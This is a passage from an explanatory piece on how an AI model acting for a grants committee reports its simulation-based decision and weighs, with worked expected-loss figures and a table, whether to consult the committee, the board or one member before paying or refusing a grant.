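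If time runs out in the simulation before the committee decides, the assistant should treat the lack of a decision as a result and predict what follows from it. In the grants example, the application lapses.

### Reporting to the committee and asking first

An assistant that acts on a simulation should tell the committee what it did and what the decision depended on. For version C, the assistant would report that two documents conflict, that it put the chance of eligibility at 58 per cent, and that the most likely single branch ended in ineligibility. It should identify any branch in which members set aside a rule, and give the estimates that would change the answer if they were wrong. It should also explain how the committee can undo the decision and by when, and propose a question for the next meeting, such as whether the bylaws set the threshold for every grant or only a minimum.

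The assistant can tell the committee, "The result depends on one vote on an appeal," which is enough for the committee to check the reasoning. It need not announce that a particular member would probably vote against the text of a rule, and it can show her that estimate privately so that she can correct it.

Whether to ask before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a is the loss from wrongly paying the grant and b is the loss from wrongly refusing it, the expected loss is 0.42a from paying now and 0.58b from refusing now. The assistant should ask if the loss from the delay and trouble of asking is smaller than both. The table uses assumed losses of 1 for a mistake the committee can correct at its next meeting, 3 for an unrecoverable payment, and 4 for a refusal that forces the applicant to close.

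| Situation | Pay now | Refuse now | Ask if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee can correct either mistake | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| It cannot recover a payment | 1.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| It cannot recover a payment, and the applicant would close | 1.26 | 2.32 | 1.26 |

Asking is most useful in the last case, where neither mistake can be undone, but an answer that arrives after the deadline is no better than a refusal. The assistant may be able to lower the stakes by making its action reversible. It could reserve the money and tell the applicant that the award depends on the committee's approval, or ask whoever set the deadline to extend it.

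A full meeting is not always necessary either. Suppose both mistakes carry a loss of 1, so that paying now has an expected loss of 0.42. The assistant could instead ask the foundation's board which document governs. There is a 30 per cent chance that the board names the bylaws, in which case the assistant can pay without risk. Otherwise it refuses, with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

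If the assistant instead asks the fifth supporter how she would vote on an appeal, there is a 40 per cent chance that she would vote to reverse, which makes the group eligible whichever document governs. Otherwise the assistant refuses, with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Asking her therefore reduces the expected loss more than asking the board does. But her answer only forecasts her vote, and asking her alone gives her an influence over the grant that the other eight members don't have. The board's answer would bind the committee and settle the same dispute for later grants, so the assistant should ask the board even if the reply comes too late for this applicant.
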